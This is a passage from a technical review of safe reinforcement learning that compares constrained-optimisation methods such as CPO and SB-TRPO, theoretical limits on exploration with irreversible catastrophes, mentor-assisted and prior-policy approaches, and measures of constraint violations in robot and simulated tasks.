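λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η is a step size. It then changes its policy slightly to increase the reward minus λ times the cost, and collects a new batch.

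The effect of one violation depends on the limit. The table shows how much the Lagrange multiplier changes after a batch of 30 episodes, in multiples of η. The last column shows how many batches without violations it takes to bring the multiplier back down.

| Cost limit d | No violation | One violation | Clean batches to undo one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.017 | none needed |
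| 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 | 3 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | +0.032 | 33 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.033 | no number is enough |

With d = 0.05, the robot could fall once in each of three batches and use up its whole budget, while the penalty for a fall dropped after each batch. With d = 0, every fall raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of Lagrangian methods at a limit of zero. The result depends heavily on the starting penalty, because a low one permits unsafe behaviour and a high one keeps the agent overcautious.

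A high penalty for violations multiplies the errors in the agent's risk estimates. It would do no harm if the agent knew the true risks, because a safe action would incur no penalty. Suppose a perfectly safe route earns 1 per trip, but the robot estimates its risk of a violation at 0.002. With a penalty of 100, the route seems to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a penalty of 1,000, it seems to be worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot stays at the depot.

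Tight limits can require a large multiplier λ. In the example with two routes, the robot is indifferent between them when λ = 1/(2d), which is 10 for d = 0.05 and 100 for d = 0.005. Vaswani and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal λ is at most about 2/((1 − γ)ζ). Their algorithm caps λ at this bound, which grows to infinity as ζ approaches zero.

### How one violation changes a trust-region step

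Constrained policy optimization (CPO) computes each update from the current batch, without carrying over a penalty weight from earlier batches. It estimates which small changes to the policy would increase the reward and which would increase the cost. These estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the current one, so CPO considers only policies within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of it, called the trust region. Within that region, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d. If no policy in the region meets that limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. It checks each step against the data before accepting it and shortens the step if necessary.

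With d = 0, a single violation in a batch puts the measured cost over the limit. CPO would then have to remove the entire cost in one small step, which is rarely possible, so it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost without regard to reward. In a batch without violations, every episode has a cost of zero, so the batch contains no information about which changes would be dangerous. Unless a safety critic supplies an estimate, the constraint does not restrict the step. If a policy violates the constraint in 2% of episodes, 55% of its 30-episode batches contain no violation, so whether an update optimizes only reward or only safety depends largely on chance.

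A tight limit shortens the policy's update steps even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose the current policy never violates the constraint, and a full step towards higher reward would raise the expected cost to 0.1 violations per episode. If the cost rises in proportion to the length of the step, the agent can take half the step when the limit d is 0.05, a twentieth of it when d is 0.005, and none of it when d is 0.

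### Judging a policy from 30 episodes

Both methods depend on the measured cost, which is very noisy when violations are rare. Suppose the robot makes 30 trips per update and the limit is 0.05 falls per trip. A policy then passes only if the robot falls at most once, because one fall gives an average of 0.033 and two give 0.067.

If the true risk is 0.02, the policy is well within the limit. The probability that it passes is

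0.98³⁰ + 30 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.88,

so the robot wrongly judges it unsafe about 12% of the time. A policy with a true risk of 0.10 is twice as dangerous as the limit allows, but it passes with probability

0.90³⁰ + 30 × 0.10 × 0.90²⁹ ≈ 0.18.

Over 100 updates, the robot would penalise the safe policy about 12 times, or approve the dangerous one about 18 times.

Larger batches reduce these errors. With 100 trips per update, the robot wrongly rejects the safe policy about 1.5% of the time and wrongly accepts the dangerous one about 6% of the time. But the dangerous policy averages ten falls in 100 trips. Even 30 trips would average three, which is all the robot is allowed in total.

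If the limit and both risks were ten times lower, the robot would need about 300 trips per update to judge the policies as reliably as it did with 30. If it still made only 30 trips, a single fall would put the measured fall rate over the new limit of 0.005. A policy with twice the permitted risk would still pass 74% of the time, because that is its chance of completing 30 trips without a fall.

The limits in common benchmarks are too high to reveal this problem. With a limit of 25 violations per episode, an agent at the limit commits about 500 violations in a batch of 20 episodes. If the violations are independent, the measured average is typically within about 5% of the true one. With a limit of 0.05, an agent at the limit commits only one violation on average in a batch of the same size.

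### Safe policies that do nothing useful

CPO's recovery steps reduce the cost, but Kanwar and colleagues find that they often produce extremely cautious policies. A robot that has learned to stay away from every obstacle may also stay away from its goal. To earn more reward, it would usually have to accept a slightly higher cost for a while. CPO does not allow this when d = 0, so the agent remains stuck with a policy that is fairly safe but useless.

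Safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO) has no separate recovery phase. Each update must achieve a fixed share β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and the algorithm uses the rest of the step to increase reward. Its developers normally set β to 0.75. With β = 1, the idealised rule matches constrained policy optimization (CPO) with a cost limit of zero.

To find the update, SB-TRPO calculates the best step for reward and the best step for safety, and then mixes them. Let a be the predicted increase in cost from the reward step, and b the predicted decrease from the safety step. The share of the safety step in the mixture is

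μ = (a + βb)/(a + b),

or zero if the reward step alone reduces the cost enough. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the safety step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, μ is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. The mixture lowers the cost by 0.83 × 2 − 0.17 × 1 = 1.5, which is 75% of the possible reduction. CPO would take the safety step alone.

With exact estimates and small enough steps, this update always reduces the cost if any reduction is possible. It also does not lower the reward, provided the safety step does not conflict with it. In practice, the estimates come from a limited number of episodes. After a batch with no violations, a and b are both estimated as zero, so SB-TRPO, like CPO, takes the full reward step even if the policy can still cause violations.

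Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other algorithms on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, all with a cost limit of zero. A robot had to navigate safely in six of the tasks and move without exceeding a speed limit in the other two. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps, with 20,000 steps per update, and repeated every run five times. The table gives the results at the end of training for five of the tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the average reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

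| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Point Button | 47%, 0.9 | 76%, −2.4 | 62%, −0.44 | 18%, 0.58 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 75%, 0.23 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 | 58%, 510 |

On the first three tasks, CPO was the safest of these four algorithms but had a negative reward, which can happen when a robot moves away from its goal. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a penalty for violations with a trust region, received almost no reward. PPO-Lagrangian received more but violated the constraint in more than half of its episodes.

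The researchers also measured the angle between each update and the direction that would increase reward fastest. For CPO, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little to increase reward or reduced it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that CPO spent much of its time in recovery. For SB-TRPO on Car Circle, the angle was mostly between 60 and 70 degrees.

Over-caution did not occur on every task. On Hopper Velocity, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, perhaps because a robot can stay below a speed limit and still move forward. Navigation tasks, by contrast, often require a robot to pass close to hazards to reach its goal.

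SB-TRPO earned more reward partly by accepting more violations. On Car Goal, a third of its episodes still contained at least one violation after 20 million steps, and the average cost was 18 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a training run has 20,000 of them, so a third would be more than 6,000 unsafe episodes. Raising β made the policies safer but lowered their reward, and the trade-off was almost linear. Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety on the hardest tasks. It also works only with a limit of zero.

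They argue that a positive limit is the wrong way to require complete safety, because designers end up adjusting it until the algorithm learns. They estimate that learning requires a cost of around 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on one of the pushing tasks, and well below 1 on the circling and speed-limit tasks. These figures are close to SB-TRPO's own costs at the end of training, so they may depend on the algorithm as well as the task.

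SB-TRPO normally runs without critics. Adding them raised its average reward on Point Button from 1.9 to 5.0, but also raised its cost from 15 to 36. The researchers suggest that the reward critic learned quickly from frequent rewards while the cost critic had too few violations to learn from, which fits the tendency of such critics to underestimate danger. Removing the critics from CPO had no clear effect.

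### When early penalties stop exploration

Heavy penalties for each violation can also make an agent overcautious, even without an explicit limit. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, attribute this partly to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on an agent. An agent makes most of its mistakes early in training, so if the penalties are severe, it may learn to treat nearly everything as dangerous and stop exploring before it can learn otherwise.

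They demonstrate this with Island Navigation, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. The agent earns a reward only at the goal. They used four maps so that the agent could not memorise a route, and trained it with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

After its early failures, the agent gave low values to all states, including those far from the water. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps, and it did not reach the goal reliably. This policy avoided the penalty, so the agent had no reason to change it. Violations eventually correct an agent that underestimates a danger, but overestimates can persist because the agent may never collect the evidence against them.

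A yes/no label does not include the distance to the nearest water. When the researchers also gave the agent this distance, measured in squares, it assigned low values to squares beside the water and high values to squares further away. It explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

Since an agent does not normally know this distance, Mani and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps that remained until a violation. If the robot falls at step 50, the state at step 40 gets the label 10. If an episode contains no violation, all its states get the highest label, which means "no violation within the network's prediction range". The network learns to predict the probability of each label, and the agent receives these probabilities along with its observation of the current state.

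The method turns each violation into graded labels for many states. It leaves the constraint and the update rule unchanged, so researchers can add it to an existing algorithm.

Mani and colleagues added it to four algorithms, including CPO, and tested them on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In one task, a robotic hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. The table shows the average number of drops during training and the reward at the end.

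| Algorithm | Drops without the network | Drops with it | Reward without it | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 3,831 | 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

The number of drops fell by 20% to 31%, and the reward rose for all four algorithms, although some of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In a driving task with a limit of one collision per episode, the network raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced the total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997.

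Sauté RL adds the remaining violation allowance to the agent's observation. It kept to the limit better than the other algorithms in two navigation tasks with a limit of 10, but it had the most violations in the pen and driving tasks, where the limits were much tighter. Mani and colleagues suggest that in the pen and driving tasks, the allowance gives the agent no information about its safety until a violation has already happened. With a limit of 10, the allowance can shrink several times before the agent reaches the limit.

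The researchers also varied how strongly the algorithms prioritised safety, by changing CPO's cost limit or the initial Lagrange multiplier in a Lagrangian method. Stricter settings led to fewer violations during training and a lower final reward, with or without the new network. The network improved this trade-off, and it helped more at stricter settings.

Part of the benefit comes from training the network on episodes from earlier policies, since it helped less when trained only on episodes from the current policy. Giving CPO a single number for the probability of a violation did not help, because CPO's own cost critic already provides similar information.

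The network can also miss dangers that are many steps away. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent that enters the track can no longer avoid that state, but the network rates the entrance as safe because the violation is still far off.

The network needs violations before it can estimate distances, so it cannot help the agent avoid the first ones. Starting with a network trained on another task might prevent some of them. In one experiment, a network trained on a task where a robot presses buttons was reused on a task where the robot has to reach a goal. Without further training, the network helped CPO learn faster and meet its cost limit sooner, but the final policy was worse than with a network trained on the new task from the start, because the two tasks had different hazard layouts. When the transferred network continued to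 train on the new task, final performance was about the same as with a new network, and the agent still met the limit sooner.

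## What must be assumed before untried actions can be explored

The methods described so far need some violations before they can recognise a danger. An agent that is allowed none, or has used up its budget, must judge whether an untried action is safe before taking it. It cannot do this from its own experience alone, so it needs an assumption about its environment or outside help.

### Two worlds that look the same

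A short argument shows why. It has four premises:

1. The agent can find out what an action does only by taking it.
2. Two worlds are possible. They agree on everything the agent has seen so far, but an untried action leads to the highest reward forever in one and to catastrophe in the other.
3. The catastrophe is irreversible, and the agent gets no second attempt.
4. The agent has to do well in whichever world it is in.

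Suppose an untried action brings a reward in one world and ruin in another. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it takes the action, so it makes the same choice in both. If it takes the action, it is ruined in the bad world, and if it never does, it misses the reward in the good one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that takes the action with probability p fails with probability 1 − p in the good world and p in the bad one, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

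A violation budget weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose only one of the delivery robot's 20 routes is safe and the robot always falls on the others. If three falls are permitted, the robot can try three routes, which gives it a 15% chance of finding the safe one.

Any guarantee for an agent that explores requires dropping at least one premise. An agent that must be safe but need not earn any reward can stand still. Most reinforcement learning theory drops irreversibility, either by resetting the agent after each episode or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious way to drop it, which is to compare the agent only with what was still possible from its current state. An agent in Hell counts as successful by that measure, because no action there is better than any other.

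### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that meeting even a lenient standard, asymptotic optimality, leads to disaster for agents that act in one endless run without resets. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current position.

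The theorem assumes one thing about the true environment, that no course of action brings the agent's expected future reward ever closer to the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

Under this condition, the agent will follow every course of action that a computer program could specify, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, infinitely often. Suppose it followed one such course from one such situation only 99 times. Another computable environment is identical to the true one up to the hundredth attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would behave there exactly as it does in the true environment, and its reward would stay below the maximum by a fixed amount. It would therefore not be optimal in that environment, which contradicts the starting assumption.

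Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to try a sequence of actions that would destroy it with a probability of at least 1%. It will take such opportunities infinitely often. Its chance of surviving 300 attempts is at most about 5%, its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 1 in 23,000, and the chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. So with probability one, either the agent is destroyed or the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

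The theorem does not establish when the destruction will happen, and it could be very late. It also depends on requiring the agent to do well even in contrived environments that give a reward only after the hundredth attempt. An agent that considers such environments unlikely can stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. If it tries this action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying again would reduce the agent's expected future reward by a tenth, so it never does. The agent may miss a reward that begins at step 1,000, but the same reasoning would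 let it leave a possibly fatal action untried.

### Why a mentor may not be enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that an agent may need trial and error even when it can ask a mentor who knows what is safe. In the paper's model, the agent faces a new situation at each step and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

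The theorem concerns agents that ask the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps as the run gets longer. In the worst case, the expected regret of any such agent approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent knows all the numbers in advance, and similar situations carry similar risks.

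The proof spreads a small risk over many unrelated cases. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe in each. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 at its midpoint, averaging 1 in 40,000. An answer about one section gives no information about the others. In a run of a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−450,000/40,000), or about 1 in 77,000.

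This worst case requires a safety rule that gets more complicated as runs get longer. If the rule's complexity is limited, the agent can learn it from the mentor. The agent's only feedback in this model is the mentor's answers, so the theorem does not cover an agent that survives its violations and learns from them.

### A safe starting policy and an expert who labels actions

SABRE, the algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, lets an agent learn whether an action is safe without taking it. Between episodes, an expert labels actions as safe or unsafe in any state the agent has visited, including actions it did not take. Bennett and colleagues also assume that the true safety rule is among the candidate rules, and that the agent starts with a known safe policy. For example, a cleaning robot could stay where it is. In other applications, the agent could end the episode early or hand control to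 a person.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find all the policies that are safe under every remaining candidate rule. The known safe policy always qualifies.
2. Give the agent a reward of 1 for each visit to a state in the region of disagreement, where the safety of some action is uncertain. Train it to earn as much of this reward as possible, using only policies from step 1.
3. Run the trained policy for a batch of episodes and record the states it visits.
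4. Ask the expert about every uncertain action in those states, and discard the rules that the answers contradict.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then return to step 1, where more policies may now qualify.
6. After as many rounds as an episode has steps, train a policy for the real reward, again using only policies that are certain to be safe.

The cleaning robot can therefore drive to the top of a staircase if the way there is safe, and its owner can later label rolling forward as unsafe. Each return to step 1 extends the agent's knowledge by one time step. After three rounds, for example, the agent knows, with few exceptions, which actions are safe in the first three time steps of any safe policy.

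The agent never takes an unsafe action during training, because it runs only policies that are safe under every remaining candidate rule. This guarantee is certain, but the guarantee on the final policy's quality has a small probability of failing. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the accepted shortfall in reward, while the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 takes at least 100 times as many episodes but only about three times as many labels.

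Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated problem with five steps per episode and four actions. The agent could learn about safety quickly on a low-reward path but could learn little about it on a high-reward one. SABRE took the low-reward path first and received negative rewards for most of the 7,000 episodes before finding a policy about as good as PPO's. PPO, which ignored safety, took many unsafe actions. SABRE took none, and it used labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

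The guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Suppose every candidate rule is a speed limit, but the safe speed also depends on whether the ground is wet. If the expert labels 15 km/h as safe on a dry day, SABRE will treat it as safe in the rain. A wrong label can cause a similar failure, because SABRE may discard the true rule and never reconsider it. An expert who is right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of answering 200 questions without a mistake.

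The expert must also be able to recognise danger by looking. A homeowner can see that a staircase is dangerous for a robot vacuum cleaner, but nobody at the depot can tell by looking which routes carry a 2% risk of a fall.

### Assuming that danger changes gradually

A policy that is safe in every state may not exist. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h, one metre from a brick wall, where even a racing driver has no safe action left.

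The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore checks not only that the next action is safe but also that safe actions will remain available until the end of the episode. It assumes that each action in each state has a safety score f, and that the action is safe with probability

μ(f) = e^f / (1 + e^f).

The score is a weighted sum of known features, and the agent estimates the weights from yes/no labels. Similar states and actions have similar features, so a small change in the state or action cannot change the score much. The designer also supplies a conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, which limits how far the state can move in one step.

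Together, these assumptions limit how quickly the score can fall. Before each action, the agent takes a cautious estimate of the current score and subtracts the largest fall possible by the end of the episode. The result must be at least a threshold z. To be safe for 50 steps with 99% probability, an agent has to be about 99.98% safe at each step, which corresponds to z = 8.5. (The paper's theorem multiplies the chances that each step is unsafe, apparently by mistake.)

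Suppose the score is at least 12, with 20 steps left, and even the conservative policy could lower it by 0.1 per step. Those steps could take up 2 points, which leaves 1.5 for acting less cautiously. Once those 1.5 points are gone, the agent has to follow the conservative policy.

The tests of LoBiSaRL used 100 randomly generated 20 × 20 grids, with 50 steps per episode and ten labelled examples to start from. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The table gives average results, with reward measured relative to an agent that ignored safety.

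| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Chooses at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Models safety as a linear function | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead eliminated the last 3.3 unsafe actions and reduced the reward by about a tenth. But the researchers generated the safety functions to fit the model that LoBiSaRL assumes, so they did not test what happens when that assumption is false. If danger appears abruptly, as when the robot's wheels slide, the calculated limit on how far the score can fall is wrong and the guarantee fails.

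### Safe regions the agent can never reach

Other methods use smoothness to expand a set of safe policies step by step. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start with at least one policy that meets the cost limit d. Their algorithm adds a new policy π to the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

(worst plausible cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D is a distance that limits how much the expected cost can differ between the two policies. With a limit of 5 and a worst plausible cost of 3, the algorithm can add policies up to a distance of 2. If new data reduce the worst plausible cost to 1, it can add policies up to a distance of 4.

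The agent first spends a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies it expects to learn most from, then pursues reward. If it pursued reward from the start, it might never collect the data needed to reach the best policy, which may lie outside the initial set of safe policies.

The changes in behaviour that the theory permits can be tiny. The distance D counts any change at every step of the episode, and each time allows for its effect on all the steps. In an episode of 100 steps with a cost of up to 1 per step, D is already 10 or more if the new policy's actions could shift the next state by 0.1% of the standard deviation of the random noise. As and colleagues therefore also built a practical version for tasks such as control from camera images. They report significantly fewer violations with it than with comparison methods.

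Some safe policies remain out of reach however much data the agent collects. A robot might be stable below 12 km/h, shake until it falls over between 12 and 14, and be stable again above 14. The agent can raise its speed towards 12, but the closer it gets, the less margin it has for the next step. To cross the gap, it would need enough margin to jump from below 12 to above 14, and more data on slow driving does not narrow the gap. Data collected below 12 km/h also can't show whether driving above 14 is safe, so the agent stays below 12 and gives up any reward available at higher speeds.

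### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove a positive result for cases in which the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations that the policies in a class can sort into two groups in every possible way. For speed limits it is 1, because no speed limit permits 15 km/h and forbids 10 km/h. If the VC dimension is finite, the result also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a small part of the range.

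The other assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's choice, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The 2025 paper illustrates this with medical scans. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption can hold only if the agent's description of the scans places the two spots far apart.

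The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. It uses the weights to propose an action, but takes that action only if the mentor has chosen the same one in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Updating the weights keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the risk of each mistake small.

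With these two safeguards, the agent's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that approaches zero as the run gets longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also approaches zero. The bound covers the whole learning run, as a violation budget does, but it only limits the agent's risk relative to the mentor's, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor can be just as careless.

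Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible and it never gets a reset. The 2025 paper shows that it can, under similar assumptions and even with infinitely many states. Its proof splits the agent's loss of reward into the part from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the part from choosing worse actions in those states. The algorithm never observes the risks, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every assignment of risks that satisfies local generalization. The researchers can therefore treat reaching worse states as the catastrophe to avoid, and the same guarantee limits the loss of reward.

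The lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions used to describe a state. The table shows the resulting number of questions, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions n | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
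| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent would in practice never become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover a high-dimensional space, and suggest starting the agent with recorded data. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It also relies on a perfect measure of similarity between states, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, it does not ask when it should.

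When Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, expects to learn a lot from a mentor's actions, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise, it maximises the reward it expects. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control approaches zero. The agent's expected reward eventually matches the mentor's and can exceed it.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose about 7% of Mentee's steps. The researchers stress that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may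 still generalise badly and walk into a trap.

An agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who gets serious food poisoning and is more careful with food afterwards. Their model does not include such experiences. A yes/no signal registers them only if the designer counts them as violations, and then they use up some of the few violations permitted.

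### Starting from a prior policy

Designers often have a cautious policy from a simulator or old recordings. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback and assumes that it meets the cost limit under every model of the environment that is plausible at the start. The paper also assumes that the agent's learned model is calibrated, meaning that, with high probability, the true effect of every action lies within the model's margin of error.

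Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far and a cautious estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the prior policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent goes ahead. If not, the prior policy chooses the action. With a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 2, an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5 is acceptable and one with 3.5 is not. (This ignores the discount on future costs.)

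SOOPER keeps its cost estimate cautious by adding a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, and the proof requires this penalty to be large. For example, suppose a task has four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a margin of error of two standard deviations. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 6 to the estimated cost of a single step. The agent will therefore often fall back on the prior policy at first.

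SOOPER improves its policy inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the model more accurate, so the prior policy has to take over less often.

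Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the limit in every learning episode. In experiments on five simulated tasks, they trained the prior policy with slightly wrong dynamics and continued learning with the correct ones. The measured cost, averaged over batches of 128 episodes, stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, SOOPER earned about as much reward as the best comparison method that also met the limit, or more. It also met the limit when it learned from camera images and when its prior policy came from two million recorded steps.

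They then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a prior policy from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car's average reward roughly doubled and the measured cost stayed within the limit. These experiments estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. This worked well, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

### Checking a policy against many possible worlds

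Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty about the environment more directly. Their algorithm randomly samples possible environments and looks for a policy that stays within a slightly stricter cost limit in all of them. If at least one sampled environment is close enough to the real one, the policy is safe in the real one too. The agent normally pursues reward, and explores only when its policy would not collect enough new information.

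The number M of environments needed for a guarantee is at least

log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ))).

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, k is the number of state variables, and B limits how wrong the initial model can be. The chance that a random function stays close to zero everywhere is e^(−φ), so φ is larger when the function has to stay closer to zero. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, the guarantee requires 444 environments for one state variable and about 1.5 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in simulation and on a real robot, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

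They also assume that some policy stays below the cost limit by a fixed margin in every environment that is plausible at the start. This is stronger than requiring a positive Slater constant, which concerns only the real environment. With a limit of 0.01 violations per episode, the margin can be at most 0.01, so either the initial model has to be very accurate or the starting policy has to be extremely cautious.

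The guarantees in Vignola et al., Wendl et al. and As et al. all concern expected cost, so they do not enforce a limit on the number of violations. All three methods also assume that the agent survives its violations, because they reset it after each episode.

Their theory takes the cost function as given, and the agent learns only how its surroundings respond to its actions. The race car's designers know that hitting a tyre is a violation, but not exactly how the car will steer. An agent with only a yes/no signal may not know in advance what triggers a violation. ActSafe and SOOPER also require the cost to change smoothly from one state to the next, whereas a violation indicator jumps from 0 to 1. Vignola and colleagues do not list smoothness among their assumptions.

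If every model the designer considers plausible omits a hazard, the prior policy may be unsafe from the first episode. The cautious estimates do not protect against that hazard, because they allow only for errors within the model's stated margin. Wendl and colleagues leave two extensions to future work: constraints that hold with high probability in particular states, and learning in a single run without resets.

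## How few violations learning has needed in experiments

In experiments, agents that learn from scratch with neural networks have committed hundreds to millions of violations. Totals of about ten come from problems in which the learner adjusts only a few settings, or from agents that start with skills learned from a large set of labelled examples. Researchers measure violations in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. The most common measure excludes violations committed during learning.

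### Ways to measure violations

Benchmark papers usually report the finished policy's average cost per episode. Some also report the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. If each violation has a cost of 1, multiplying the cost rate by the number of steps gives the number of violations during training, which is what a violation budget limits. When a failure ends the episode, researchers often report the failure rate, which is the share of episodes that end in failure.

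Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that these measures overlook how long each violation lasts. They compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They consider the eight-step run more harmful and less informative, because steps deep inside an unsafe area reveal little about where its edge is.

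Their own measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They divide the longest unbroken run of violations in each episode by the episode's length, then take the highest result in each batch. EMCC is the average of these highest results over a stage of training, or over only the worst batches in that stage. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an unbroken violation lasting half an episode.

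The table shows how much the assessment of an algorithm can depend on the measure used. In Circle2D, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Point Goal and Point Circle are navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Each training total is the cost rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Task and cost limit | Algorithm | Final cost per episode | Violations in training | EMCC, last third of training |
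|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, hardest level (5) | CPO | 8.3 | about 110,000 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, hardest level (5) | WCSAC | 0.01 | about 110,000 | 0.50 |
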